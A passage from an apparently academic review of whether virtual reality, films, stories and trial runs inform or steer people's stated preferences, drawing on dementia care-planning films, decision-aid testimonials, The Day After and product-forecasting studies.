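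Headsets can also make people feel ill. People who reported no discomfort valued the larger programme at £6.76 more than the smaller one. Among those with the most discomfort, the difference was £1.73 and not statistically significant. Chung links this to Fang and colleagues (2020), who also found that discomfort in a headset altered people's valuations. People could therefore seem indifferent to how much forest a programme protects because they feel too ill to think about it.

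People who felt more present in the forest responded more to the difference in area, as did those who found the survey more realistic. This does not show that greater realism would improve people's answers, because Chung did not vary realism or presence within the headset group. People who concentrate well may both feel more present and pay more attention to percentages. If so, better graphics would not help people who concentrate less well.

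### Steadier answers after the headset comes off

A strong sense of presence does not guarantee stable answers. In *The utilization of immersive virtual environments for the investigation of environmental preferences*, Birenboim, Dijst and colleagues asked people in the Netherlands to ride a real bicycle on a fixed stand while a headset showed them a Dutch street. The researchers varied the greenery, the width of the cycle path and the number of other people. After each stretch, participants rated how attractive, safe and enjoyable it was, selecting their answers inside the simulation by looking at them. They repeated the whole experiment a week later.

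Participants felt much more present in the virtual street than a comparison group did with still images, but the ratings they gave inside the simulation agreed poorly from one week to the next. The rankings of the streets they made on a laptop after taking off the headset were satisfactorily stable.

Birenboim and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the equipment distracted people during the first session. If so, a longer practice session would help, and researchers should be wary of any experiment in which people answer immediately after using a headset for the first time. But the method differed as well as the timing. On the laptop, people ranked the streets against one another, with still images to remind them of each. A ranking may be easier to repeat than a score out of seven, and people could have ranked the pictures without thinking much about the ride. To separate these explanations,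 researchers would need to have some people in each session rank the streets inside the headset.

Researchers can let people explore a simulation, then have them take off the headset and answer later with the facts in front of them. The delay would let any nausea or excitement subside, but it would not remove a bias caused by the simulation itself, such as one from an unusually beautiful tree.

### How to tell learning from steering

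Suppose an experiment finds that a simulation reduces error and halves the value people put on a nature reserve. People may have learned from the simulation how little land was at stake, or it may have made the reserve look dull. A larger sample would not show which explanation is right, so researchers need an experiment in which the two explanations predict different answers.

One way to tell whether virtual reality reduces error or changes the answer is to compare people who already know what the simulation shows with people who don't. Someone who has often walked beside a seawall has little to learn from a 30-second video of one. In an invented example, people who have never seen a seawall would pay $50 for one after reading a description and nothing after watching a video, while people who live near one would pay nothing in either case. That would suggest that the newcomers learned from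 the video what the residents already knew. If the residents would also pay $50 after the description and nothing after the video, the video would probably be steering both groups. The comparison is between how much each group's answers change, so it works even if residents and newcomers want different things to begin with, as they may well.

Another way to check is to alter details that should make no difference. A researcher could show the marsh from two altitudes while keeping its area the same, or have two designers render the same trees at the same heights. If the answers barely change, people are probably responding to the facts. If people's ranking of the trees reverses whenever the designer changes, the designers are influencing the result.

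Researchers can also measure mistakes directly by asking questions that have correct answers, without assuming that any taste stayed the same. Bateman and colleagues describe a study by Hibbard and others in which people had to pick the best of several health insurance plans from satisfaction ratings. With numbers alone, 45% chose an inferior plan, compared with 16% when visual cues were added. A choice experiment could include a few options that are worse in every respect than an alternative and count how often people choose them. The Belgian street experiment could not do this because its design had excluded such choices to get more information from a small sample.

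Researchers can also measure whether a simulation makes people's beliefs more accurate. According to Matthews and colleagues, Fiore and others (2009) found that people formed more accurate beliefs about the risk of forest fires after using a three-dimensional simulation. If choices change mainly among the people whose beliefs improve, learning is the more likely explanation. If choices change just as much among people whose beliefs were already accurate, something else in the simulation is responsible.

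For an unprecedented option, researchers have no residents to compare with the newcomers and only some of the facts to check beliefs against. The simulation's designers have to invent the rest, including how the place looks and how its inhabitants behave. Researchers could still give several teams the same known facts and ask each to build its own simulation. If people welcome the outcome in one simulation and reject it in another, their answers depend on what the teams made up.

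## Do films and stories inform people or persuade them?

The designers of a simulation have to invent part of what people see, whereas a documentary film can show something real. Doctors in the United States have tried showing short films to people planning their care for an illness they may one day have. But a film-maker decides whom to film and what to leave out, and a storyteller can make similar choices. Viewers who change their minds may have learned something, or the film may only have persuaded them.

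Much of the best evidence concerns advanced dementia. The condition is common, not unprecedented, but it shares a difficulty with Nozick's experience machine, which is that the people who go through it cannot report back. Patients with advanced dementia can no longer communicate, so they cannot say whether they got the care they wanted.

### Two minutes with a patient

For *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (2009), Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues recruited 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read each of them a description of advanced dementia, an incurable brain disease that leaves people unable to communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. The researchers randomly chose 94 of them to watch a two-minute film as well. It shows a woman with the disease who doesn't respond when others try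 to talk to her. Someone then pushes her in a wheelchair and, in the last scene, feeds her pureed food.

Everyone then chose which of three levels of care they would want in that condition. Life-prolonging care meant everything a modern hospital can do, including resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care excluded those two but allowed hospital admission and antibiotics. Comfort care meant only relieving symptoms, with a hospital stay if needed for comfort. Six weeks later Volandes asked again by telephone and reached 89% of each group.

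| | Description only | Description and film |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The film raised the share choosing comfort care by 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 34.

The film also seems to have taught people about advanced dementia. Before and after, participants answered five true-or-false questions, such as whether the disease is curable and whether patients can recognise their families. Viewers averaged 4.5 correct answers afterwards, and the others 3.8. Volandes and colleagues report gains of 2.4 and 1.5, which implies starting scores of 2.1 and 2.3, no better than guessing.

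Repetition may explain part of the film's effect. The narration repeated the description that the interviewer had just read aloud, so the viewers heard the facts twice and everyone else heard them once. A third group that heard the description twice, without pictures, would have shown how much the repetition mattered.

Other results from the trial are mixed. People with good health literacy, measured with a short test of medical vocabulary, had about four times the odds of choosing comfort care, after adjustment for race and for the film. The film's effect was about the same size, as one would expect if it conveyed to everybody what the more literate participants had already understood from the words. However, having known somebody with advanced dementia was not among the factors associated with choosing comfort care. An association would be expected if seeing the disease changes people's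 minds, although a modest one could easily go unnoticed among 200 people.

### Why so few viewers changed their minds

Some of the difference between 6% and 29% is automatic. When nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer, second answers will usually match first answers even if people pick at random in the same proportions. To see how much this matters, imagine writing every first answer in a group on a slip of paper, then having each member draw a slip at the second interview. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the four answers, the chance that a person's answer changes is

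1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²).

This comes to 1 − (0.862² + 0.085² + 0.043² + 0.011²), or 25%, for the viewers and 53% for those who heard only the description.

The viewers changed their answers at 24% of the random rate, and the others at 54%. If the viewers had also changed at 54%, about 11 of the 84 whom Volandes reached would have given a new answer, but only five did. On this calculation, about two-thirds of the gap between the groups arose because more viewers chose the same thing, and the remaining third because individual viewers were steadier in their answers.

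Volandes and colleagues report a similar measure called kappa, which is 0 when answers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.79 for the viewers and 0.35 for the description group. The slips of paper give 0.76 and 0.46. The published values would normally use the second round of answers as well as the first, and the lower value for the description group suggests that some of its members had moved towards comfort care by then. If so, the gap had narrowed, and people who had only heard the description were slowly arriving at the answer the viewers gave immediately. The people Volandes could not reach may also account for part of the discrepancy.

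The interviewer may also have helped keep participants' answers steady. Volandes filmed and edited the video himself, did the first interviews with one colleague, and made all the follow-up calls. Both interviewers knew who had watched the video. They followed a script, but a participant may still be reluctant to tell the person who showed them a moving film that it no longer affects them.

Even the rise from 64% to 86% could in principle come from lower choice error, since most people already chose comfort care. If we treat the decision as comfort care against everything else and assume that everyone shares the same values, kd in the random utility model would have to rise from 0.58 to 1.83. So k would have to triple, a far larger change than the 31% that Matthews and colleagues estimated for their beach videos.

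A later trial helps to rule out this explanation. According to the review *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) studied 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. Half heard a description of the possible goals of care. The other half also watched a six-minute film and received a checklist for planning their care. Life-prolonging care was the most popular choice in the first group, at 41%, but only 22% of the second group chose it. Resuscitation was refused by 35% of the first group and 68% of the second. If the film and checklist had only reduced careless answers, the most popular choice would normally have become more popular, but its share almost halved. They evidently changed what many patients wanted, or what they thought they were choosing. The second group also scored higher on knowledge (4.1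 compared with 3.0), so learning remains a plausible reason.

### A different patient or a different scene

It is less clear whether viewers would have learned the same thing from another film. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that film-makers can favour a particular perspective, and that they filmed only one patient, a white woman. As a precaution, they had ten geriatricians and neurologists review the design and content, and Volandes used no prompts or stage directions. The review *Audio‐video decision support for patients* compares such films with documentaries, in which the film-maker's perspective always shapes the reality on screen. Even candid filming has this problem, because somebody still has to choose the patient and decide when to stop the camera.

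Many patients fit the description that the interviewer read. One might sit in a garden looking peaceful, and another might cry out whenever a nurse moves her. Neither can talk, walk or feed herself, so a film of either patient would be accurate and would produce the same score on the five questions. Viewers of the peaceful patient might well want antibiotics if they were in her place. This is a more practical form of Velleman's point about the medium, since even two films can be faithful to the same facts and leave people wanting different things.

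The film also showed viewers the disease but only told them about the treatments. A film of doctors attempting resuscitation on a frail 80-year-old would probably have pushed even more people towards comfort care. A film of the same woman recovering from pneumonia after a few days in hospital might have pushed them towards limited care. Every such film shows the patient from the outside. A viewer may find it unbearable to watch someone being fed, but the patient may feel something different.

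To test whether films inform or persuade viewers, researchers could make four films, one each of a peaceful patient, a distressed patient, a failed resuscitation and a successful course of antibiotics. Each participant would choose after watching one film and again after watching all four. If the choices varied at first and then converged, viewers would have been missing information that a single film cannot supply.

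### Families who already knew the disease

*An advance care planning video decision support tool for nursing home residents*, published in 2018 by Mitchell, Shaffer and colleagues, including Volandes, reports a trial in which the choosers had watched the disease for years. The trial covered 402 residents with advanced dementia and their proxies, the relatives or others who made medical decisions for them. It was a cluster trial, so the researchers assigned whole nursing homes to one group or the other. In 32 homes the proxies watched a 12-minute film, and the researchers told the medical team in writing which level of care the proxies preferred. In the other 32 homes the proxies saw no film.

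Within six months, 63% of residents in each group had an instruction not to send them to hospital, which was the main outcome. *Advanced Dementia*, a later presentation by Mitchell, adds that 73% of the proxies who had seen the film preferred comfort care at six months, compared with 77% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.58. The odds ratio of 3.9 in the 2009 trial lies far outside that range.

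The film did have some effects. At six months, 70% of residents in the film group had an instruction against tube-feeding, compared with 62% of the rest. At three months, staff had recorded a discussion about the goals of care for 16% of the film group, twice the share in the other homes. The largest difference was among proxies who wanted comfort care. In the film group, there were instructions against both hospital and tube-feeding in 72% of the assessments where the proxy had that preference, compared with 53% in the other group. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Video Helps Proxies Make Care Decisions for Advanced Dementia Patients* quotes Mitchell's interpretation that such films do not change preferences but help bring written instructions into line with them. That may be more useful than a change in preferences for proxies who already know what they want.

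The simplest explanation for the difference between the trials is that the proxies had little to learn. They had held the role for nine years on average, and nearly two-thirds were the resident's son or daughter. A film could show them little about the disease that they hadn't already seen, and an informative film should affect people like them less, as in the seawall example.

But the trials differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. The healthy people in the 2009 trial were choosing for themselves in an imagined future, while the proxies were choosing for someone else in the present. The earlier film showed a patient, while the later one described levels of care. There was also less room for change in the later trial, because 62% of the proxies already preferred comfort care before any of them saw the film, as Mitchell, Palmer and colleagues report in *Level of Care Preferences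 Among Nursing Home Residents With Advanced Dementia*. In her presentation, Mitchell lists this among her explanations, along with the late stage of the disease and the fact that the film was not part of routine care.

The same interviews suggest that many proxies lacked a different kind of information, about how long the resident would live. Proxies who expected the resident to die within six months had about 12 times the odds of other proxies of preferring comfort care, but only 13% expected it. Only a quarter said that a doctor had ever told them what health problems to expect. This association does not prove that a frank talk about survival would change people's choices.

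*Advance Care Planning Video Intervention Among Long-Stay Nursing Home Residents* (Mitchell, Volandes and colleagues, 2020) then tested films on a much larger scale, in 360 nursing homes, and found no significant reduction in hospital transfers. According to Mitchell's presentation, staff had played a film for only 22% of the seriously ill residents or their proxies, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of watching one. *Effect of advance care planning video on do-not-hospitalize orders* (McCreedy, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of some of these homes, found more do-not-hospitalize orders where staff had the films, but still no significant fall in hospital stays.

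Laura Hanson, a geriatrician who also worked on Mitchell's 2018 trial, doubts that a film can do much alone. Her trial with 302 families tested an 18-minute film combined with a meeting between the family and the nursing home's staff. The review *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* reports that, after nine months or at the resident's death, 88% of the families offered this combination thought they agreed with the staff about the goals of care, compared with 71% of the other families. On the GeriPal podcast, Hanson said that a film needs to be anchored to the clinicians who deliver the care. She also recalled relatives who could not choose between comfort and keeping the resident functioning, and a film cannot respond when viewers reject its options.

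### Absorbed readers

In separate research, psychologists have studied how stories change opinions. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave readers a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl in a shopping mall. They used "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, when readers picture the events, feel strongly about them and lose track of their surroundings. Readers who were more absorbed were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages when asked to pick out any that rang false.

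Absorbed readers might have been people who already agreed with the story. To check, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers also agreed with the story less. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. A true report of one stabbing is weak evidence about psychiatric patients in general, and an invented one is none, so readers who respond equally to both are not weighing the story as evidence.

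This is a problem for anyone who wants to use stories about unprecedented options, because those stories are all fiction. An author can make life in a settlement on Mars sound sociable or lonely without contradicting any known fact. If Green and Brock's results carry over to these stories, telling readers that a story is made up would do little to reduce its influence on them.

The usual effect is modest, however. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard estimated that exposure to a story has an average correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that fit it, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. If half of a large group read a story and half of the whole group ended up agreeing with it, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of readers agreed, compared with 41% of non-readers. The dementia film's effect on choosing comfort care corresponds to a correlation of about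 0.25. Some stories tell people true things they did not know, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the effect was learning.

### Testimonials against statistics

Learning is easier to rule out when people already have the relevant statistics. Ubel, Jepson and Baron (2001), in *The inclusion of patient testimonials in decision aids*, asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to imagine having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. They could choose angioplasty, in which doctors widen the narrowed artery, or bypass surgery, a much bigger operation. All of them read that angioplasty helps 50% of patients and bypass surgery 75%. They also read short testimonials from imaginary patients, some who had benefited and some who had not.

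The researchers varied the ratio of successes to failures in the testimonials. To match the statistics, bypass surgery needed three successes for every failure. With one of each, the testimonials made the two treatments look equally good, even though the stated percentages favored surgery. Fewer participants chose surgery when its successes were under-represented.

A testimonial can tell a patient what recovery is like, which is relevant to the choice. But the 75% figure already covers every patient, so another success story adds no information about how often the operation works. To the extent that people took the mix of stories as a sign of their own chances, the researchers were steering them. An honest hospital could do the same by accident if satisfied patients were more willing to be filmed.

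In *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel (2005) used the same two treatments and again varied the testimonials, but they also gave some people a pictograph, a grid of small figures shaded to show how many patients in a hundred a treatment cures. The mix of testimonials had much less influence on people who saw the pictograph. People had apparently been following the stories partly because they found percentages hard to interpret, as Hsee's work on evaluability would predict. Presenting statistics vividly can therefore counteract a vivid story.

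*Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective*, a 2021 evidence review by the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, examines the use of stories in decision aids, the leaflets and videos that help patients compare treatments. It covers testimonials, anecdotes and longer stories about other people's relevant experiences. According to the review, stories can hold patients' attention and may help them learn about their options, but they can also overshadow statistics and alter choices. The review reports no standard practice for selecting or presenting them.

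Some kinds of stories are probably less likely than others to bias patients. In 2013, Victoria Shaffer and Brian Zikmund-Fisher proposed that researchers separate stories about how a treatment turned out from stories about how a patient decided or what the treatment felt like. Outcome stories can draw attention away from statistics, which convey the likely outcomes better. A patient's account of the first week after a mastectomy can describe what recovery feels like, which percentages can't, without suggesting to another woman that her own operation will succeed or fail.

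An unprecedented option has no success rates to put in a pictograph, so Fagerlin's remedy can't be used. The stories are also the only account anyone has of what the experience is like. A writer could at least produce several stories that end differently and tell readers that nobody knows which ending is most likely. But the writer would still decide how many endings are happy, and Ubel's findings on jurors suggest that readers would treat that number as a forecast.

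### Nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Although people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had lived through atomic bombs, nobody had experienced a nuclear war between superpowers, so the broadcast was a rare chance to see how a vivid film about an unprecedented outcome affects opinion.

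Many people expected the film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* describes random national telephone surveys taken on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views about armaments and nuclear war were much the same in both. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new campaign. They did find a surprising "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, who was expanding the country's nuclear arsenal at the time. But the film may not have caused this effect. ABC followed the film with a live programme on which the Secretary of State, George Shultz, defended the government's policy, and some respondents may have been reacting to him.

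Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that the opinion polls had given the wrong impression. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They focused on how much people thought about nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it, rather than on defence policy. A film can make people think about a subject far more often without changing their opinion of it, and a poll about missiles would not detect that change.

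None of this evidence is as good as a randomized trial. People decided for themselves whether to watch, and those who didn't could hardly avoid hearing about the film for weeks. The publicity may have changed opinions before the first survey, even among non-viewers. Surveys on a single evening also cannot show how long a reaction lasts, or detect one that develops slowly as people discuss the film.

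Opinions about policy may have stayed the same because the film showed that nuclear war would be terrible, which hardly anybody in 1983 doubted. People disagreed about whether more weapons or fewer would make war less likely, and scenes of a ruined city contain no evidence about that. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could be horrified by the film and still conclude that the country needed more missiles.

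The older people in Boston, by contrast, did not know what advanced dementia was like, and their choice depended on it. Somebody considering permanent life on Mars or in a simulated world would be in a similar position, so a film would probably influence them much more than *The Day After* influenced the American public. However, nobody has lived either life yet, so the film could not show a real example, as the dementia film showed a real patient.

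## Do simulations and trial runs predict later choices?

Market researchers can check a simulation against later choices because a company that launches a product finds out within months whether people buy it. The doctors who filmed advanced dementia could not make this check. Other researchers have let people try part of an outcome, such as driving an electric car for three months, and then asked them again what they wanted. Both approaches provide evidence about whether stated preferences predict later choices, but a trial can also change the preferences it is meant to measure.

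### A future market on a computer

In the early 1990s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed information acceleration, a method for forecasting sales of products so new that buyers had little to compare them with. *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products* (Urban, Weinberg and Hauser, 1994) describes its use for a two-seat electric car that a manufacturer was considering selling from 1995.

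Researchers interviewed 587 people in Los Angeles in 1991. Those assigned to the electric car first saw material meant to put them in the position of a buyer in 1995. Then, on a computer, they chose whether to watch television advertisements, hear other consumers' opinions or explore a virtual car, as a real buyer might. The manufacturer had also put an electric motor into an existing model so that people could try driving an electric car.

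People often say they will buy things that they don't end up buying. To correct for this, the researchers took 101 of the respondents through a similar simulation for the Toyota Celica, which was already on sale. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected forecast = raw forecast × (actual sales of the Celica ÷ forecast sales of the Celica).

If the simulation predicted 11,000 Celicas and Toyota sold 10,000, for example, the forecast for the electric car would fall by about 9%.

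A control product corrects for enthusiasm that the simulation creates for every car, but not for enthusiasm it creates only for the new one. Urban and his colleagues worried that their picture of 1995 would make any environmentally friendly car look attractive, so they showed 200 people the Geo Metro, a petrol car with low fuel consumption. About half first saw the material about 1995, and the rest first saw material about 1991. Any difference between the groups would show how much the imagined future raised demand for an ordinary green car, but not why, because a buyer who expects stricter environmental rules has a good reason to prefer such a car. The researchers accepted that they would need expert judgement to separate that reason from hype.

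The method also needs a control that resembles the new product. A sports car is a reasonable control for a small electric car, but there is no obvious control for permanent life on Mars.

### The showroom and the camera

Urban, Hauser and colleagues (1995), in *Information Acceleration*, tested whether a simulated showroom produced the same answers as a physical one. They recruited 177 people from the registration records of recent sporty-car buyers and randomly assigned each to one of two convertibles, a Buick Reatta or a Mazda RX-7. Some explored the car on a screen and asked a filmed salesperson questions, while others saw the actual car and talked to the same salesperson in person. Everyone used a computer for the other information sources, such as advertisements and magazine articles.

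How likely people thought they were to buy did not differ significantly between the two showrooms. It did differ significantly between the two cars, so the measure could detect at least that difference. People spent almost the same time in each showroom, about three minutes and 24 seconds.

The study divided 177 people between two showrooms and two cars, though, so it may have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the showroom. The physical visit was also artificial, with no road test or haggling over the price. The researchers compared two sets of stated intentions, so the result doesn't show that either set predicted what people bought.

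A second test concerned a blood analyser for doctors' surgeries. Doctors in 20 medical practices discussed the machine with their own technician, while doctors in 17 others watched a filmed technician who made the same recommendation as their own. Again, purchase intentions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the sample was small. Doctors who talked to their own technician rated the conversation as more influential than those who watched the film did.

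The camera study is more important because it compared forecasts with actual sales. In 1992 the researchers forecast demand for a camera with a new film format, which went on sale in August 1993. The table shows the forecasts' average monthly error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecast | Later information used | Up to May 1994 | After May 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 27% | 106% |
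| With the actual marketing plan | Prices, advertising and distribution | 5% | 72% |
| With a further correction after May | The same, and sales after May 1994 | 5% | 11% |

The company spent 30% more on advertising than it had planned at the time of the forecast, and it charged 30% more in mass-market shops and 50% more elsewhere. Adjusting the forecast for these changes is reasonable, because a forecast for one price shouldn't count as wrong when the company charges another. But the researchers made the adjustment after the launch, so the company had only the original forecast when it decided whether to go ahead.

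The trouble after May 1994 came from an article in *Consumer Reports* that criticised the camera's picture format. The simulation had included an invented magazine article that was much more favourable. The company later showed the real article to 20 people and the invented one to 22. The first group's stated probability of visiting a shop to look at the camera was only 26% of the second group's.

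From this small survey, the researchers could only tell that they should multiply their later forecasts by something between 25% and 77%, too wide a range to be much use. They therefore chose the correction that made average forecast sales after May equal average actual sales. They report it as 42%, which is consistent with a 42% cut, since a forecast that is 72% too high must be cut by that much to match actual sales (1 − 1 ÷ 1.72). The corrected forecast followed the monthly pattern fairly well, with a remaining error of 11%, but because the correction was based on actual sales, this does not show that anyone could have predicted the fall.

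The people in the simulation may have reacted to the invented article much as real readers would have if it had been published, but the researchers had guessed wrongly what critics would write. With an unprecedented option, researchers would have to guess all of the critics' reactions, and respondents could not tell whether those guesses were too favorable.

### A virtual shop and a year of sales

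Nearly 30 years later, Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg (2022), in *Virtual Reality in New Product Development*, repeated this kind of test with better technology and two products, a kitchen appliance and a gardening tool. They recruited 631 people from the retail panels of GfK, a European market-research agency, all willing to buy something in the relevant category. Of these, 181 used a headset and 450 an ordinary computer. Participants could walk round a virtual shop, visit a web shop, read reviews and operate the products before deciding whether to buy.

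GfK also supplied the sales figures for the year after each launch. The forecast of first-year sales was off by 1.9% for the kitchen appliance and 20.0% for the gardening tool. The larger error arose mostly because the company responded to disappointing sales by advertising more from the ninth month. When Harz and colleagues entered the actual advertising budget, the error fell to 0.0%, but nobody knew that budget before the launch.

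Annual totals also make a forecast look more accurate, because a month that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. The average monthly error was 18.6% for the appliance and 44.4% for the tool. The tool's error was 26.5% when the forecast used the actual advertising budget.

It isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the virtual shop. The forecasts also relied on the known size of each market and on estimates of how many people would hear about the product. They treated each simulated purchase as a 70% chance of a real one, based on earlier research into how often people carry out their intentions.

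Harz and colleagues removed the inputs to their forecasts one at a time. For the appliance, leaving out the virtual purchases raised the monthly error only from 18.6% to 22.7%. The error rose to 88.4% without a question that asked people to divide a fixed number of points among the products they would consider. For the cheaper gardening tool, the virtual purchases mattered more than the points. The error rose from 44.4% to 72.0% without the purchases and to 51.0% without the points. But people answered the points question after visiting the virtual shop, so the visit may have improved those answers too.

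Neither forecast had a comparison group that saw the products without virtual reality. In a separate laboratory experiment, Harz and colleagues divided 210 people equally between a headset, a computer and a shelf of real gardening tools. They scored how consistently each person behaved, for example whether they gave points to products they had looked at and bought one they had given points to. The headset group scored highest and the shelf group lowest. But a person can raise this score by examining more products, and the experiment did not measure what anyone later bought in a real shop.

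The sales figures have a similar gap, since they show how many people bought each product but not whether those buyers resembled the people who had bought it in the simulation. A forecast could get the total right and still be wrong about most individuals if its errors cancelled out.

### Prediction without immersion

Health researchers have more often checked predictions against individual choices, using ordinary choice experiments. In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found 14 studies that compared predictions with people's actual choices, for example about vaccination or screening, and pooled results from ten of the studies.

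The experiments correctly identified 89% of the people who went on to accept the treatment or service (95% confidence interval 77% to 95%), but only 52% of those who did not (32% to 72%). If 40 out of 100 people will accept a vaccine, an experiment with these rates would predict acceptance for about 36 of those 40 and about 29 of the other 60, so it would forecast 64 or 65 vaccinations instead of 40.

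These figures are a useful but rough baseline for immersion. The ten studies varied widely, and most of them concerned familiar kinds of care. A percentage of correctly classified patients is also a different measure from an error in monthly camera sales. To find out whether a simulation improves prediction, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a simulation or a description, then follow both groups to the same real choice.

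Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the 14 studies had tested whether estimates of trade-offs, such as willingness to pay, matched those in real life. Such tests would be the most useful evidence for deciding which estimate to trust, since virtual reality often changes these estimates, as it did for seawalls and street trees.

### Three months with an electric car

A partial sample lets people fit an option into their own lives, which a simulation can't do. In *Assessing the Impact of Direct Experience on Individual Preferences and Attitudes*, Jensen (2014) studied Danes who had an electric car for three months in a demonstration project. They chose between hypothetical electric and conventional cars before and after the trial. The first version of the survey had 369 respondents, and a second version produced similar results.

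People chose the electric car less often after they had lived with one. The weight they gave to driving range doubled, even after Jensen allowed for differences in choice error. They had a higher opinion of how the car drove and worried less about having to charge it, but they worried more about whether they could keep up their usual travel. Their attitudes to other subjects, such as the environment, did not change.

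These mixed changes look more like learning than a general effect of exposure. The participants seem to have discovered that some drawbacks mattered less than they had expected and that another mattered more. If three months of contact had merely made them fonder of the car, as in Zajonc's experiments, they should have chosen it more often, and people who had merely grown tired of it would probably not have praised the driving.

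Jensen describes a similar trial in Berlin, in which 79 people also had an electric car for three months. The share who intended to buy one fell from 64% to 51%, but the shortest range they would accept also fell, from 145 to 136 kilometres. This need not contradict the Danish result, because a driver might learn both that 136 kilometres is enough for an ordinary week and how inconvenient it is to have less.

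The evidence has some weaknesses. In *Corrigendum to “On the stability of preferences and attitudes”*, Jensen, Cherchi and Mabit (2014) corrected a table in their 2013 article on the first survey, mainly because it gave the wrong significance levels. Jensen also found that preferences differed among people who already knew they had won a place in the trial. Because the surveys compared the same people before and after, news about electric cars during those months could explain some of the change. A comparison group that waited three months without a trial car would have shown how much.

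Participants in the trial also did not have to pay for the car or worry about what it would be worth in five years. Their second set of choices was therefore as hypothetical as their first, and though better informed, it was not necessarily closer to what they would do in a dealer's showroom. The gap between hypothetical and real choices can be large. In an American study by Brownstone and others (2000), cited by Jensen, hypothetical choices alone implied that electric cars would take 42% of the market, but the estimate fell to 18% when the researchers added data on actual car purchases.

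### A chauffeur instead of a computer

Mustapha Harb and colleagues wanted to know how people would travel if they owned a self-driving car, which nobody could buy. In an experiment published in 2018, they gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the household's car and could also run errands in it alone. The researchers tracked the participants' travel during that week, the week before and the week after.

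The participants' cars covered 83% more miles in the chauffeur week. People made more evening trips and more long trips, and they also sent the car out without them. In a later experiment with a few dozen households around Sacramento, mileage rose by about 60%, and trips with no household member in the car accounted for more than half of the increase.

These experiments recorded what people did, so participants didn't have to imagine a typical week with a self-driving car. But people may hurry to use a free chauffeur they have for only one week. Someone who has been meaning to visit a distant friend might go that week, then not go again for a year. A chauffeur can also carry shopping to the door, which a self-driving car can't, but some people may hesitate to send a person out for ice cream at midnight.

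The experiments also left out the effect of other people changing their behaviour. One household driving 60% more barely affects traffic, but if a whole city did the same, traffic would be much worse and many of the extra trips would no longer seem worth making. A longer trial would reduce the effect of novelty, but only a trial that included most of the city would reproduce the traffic.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so people there can try the technology itself. Researchers can learn little about the effect of a ride by comparing passengers with people who have never taken one, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to book. Surveying passengers before and after their first ride would be better, but it would still leave out anyone too nervous to get in. To avoid this, researchers could offer free rides to a random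 half of a group and then survey everyone, including those who declined.

### Lenses that imitate the loss of sight

Health economists have let people experience part of an illness to find out how bad it is. Czoski-Murray, Carlton and colleagues (2009), in *Valuing condition specific health states using simulation contact lenses*, tried to show healthy people what it is like to have age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. Each of the 108 participants was due to wear three pairs of contact lenses with black centres of different sizes. With each pair they walked round a room, watched television and tried to read a newspaper, a large-print book and the label on a tin.

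While still wearing the lenses, they valued their sight by a method called time trade-off. It asks how many years in full health a person would consider as good as a longer period with the condition. The value is

years in full health ÷ years with the condition.

Someone who thinks four healthy years are as good as ten with poor sight gives poor sight a value of 0.4. The table compares the average values with the values that patients gave their own condition in an earlier study.

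| Sight in the better eye | People wearing lenses | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.706 | 0.757 |
| Second best | 0.681 | 0.688 |
| Second worst | 0.511 | 0.665 |
| Worst | 0.314 | 0.613 |

People wearing lenses and patients nearly agreed about mild loss of sight but not about severe loss. At the worst level, lens wearers would give up almost seven years in ten to have full health, while patients would give up fewer than four.

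One possible reason is that patients have had months or years to adapt and find new ways to cook and get about, whereas the participants had only just put the lenses in. The participants were also much younger (32 on average) than most people with the disease, and may have been thinking about careers and driving. If adaptation is the reason, the lenses simulated the first hour of blindness better than they simulated life with it years later.

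The lenses may have lowered the values for other reasons too. Before putting them in, participants gave their own health an average value of 0.960, and all but one had sight in the best of the four bands. Some people's sight stayed in that band with the lenses in, perhaps because a lens had slipped, yet the average value in those cases was only 0.706. Their sight may have worsened within the band, but the lenses were also uncomfortable for some, and the optometrist's eye drops could cause headaches. Czoski-Murray and colleagues asked participants to ignore these sensations, which is hard to do.

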